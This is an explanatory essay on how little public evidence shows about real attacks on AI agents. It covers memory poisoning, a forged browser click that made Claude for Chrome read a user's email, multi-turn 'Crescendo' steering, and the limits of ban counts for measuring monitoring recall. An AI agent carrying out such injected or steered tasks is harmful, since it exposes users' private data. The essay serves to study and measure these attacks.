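Researchers' demonstrations show that a product is vulnerable, but not that anyone has attacked its users. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four demonstrations from July 2026. One of them involved poisoned memory, as did Unit 42's demonstration on Amazon Bedrock.

In another of the four, the security firm Manifold Security showed that a browser extension could forge a click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome start a built-in task, such as reading the user's email. This worked because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click came from a person. It wasn't gradual steering, since the attacker didn't have to persuade the model of anything.

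An anonymous forum post describes someone compromising a company's internal bot over 12 messages. The length is plausible, since Crescendo attacks often need fewer turns, but the story could easily have been invented. Without logs or confirmation from the company, the post adds no evidence that such attacks happen.

### Why the reports can't give a rate

Operators' reports cover only the misuse they detect. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If the safeguards catch blunt requests more easily than requests split into smaller parts, blunt requests will be overrepresented among the 832 accounts. Published case studies are even more selective. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". That choice could make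 elaborate methods seem more common than they are, so the two biases may work in opposite directions.

None of these reports gives a recall or false-alarm rate for monitoring whole sessions in a deployed service. A count of banned accounts doesn't show either rate. An operator that catches 800 of 1,000 hostile accounts has a recall of 80%, and one that catches 800 of 100,000 has a recall of 0.8%, but they could both report 800 bans.

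Anthropic came closer to a systematic search when it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But the search covered only a group already under suspicion, and Anthropic counted research efforts rather than attempts to steer the model.

An operator could estimate how common gradual steering is by drawing sessions at random, whether or not a filter had flagged them, and having trained reviewers read each one in full. If one session in 10,000 contained such an attack, the operator would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would still miss attacks split across accounts, and the sample would consist mostly of honest users' private conversations.
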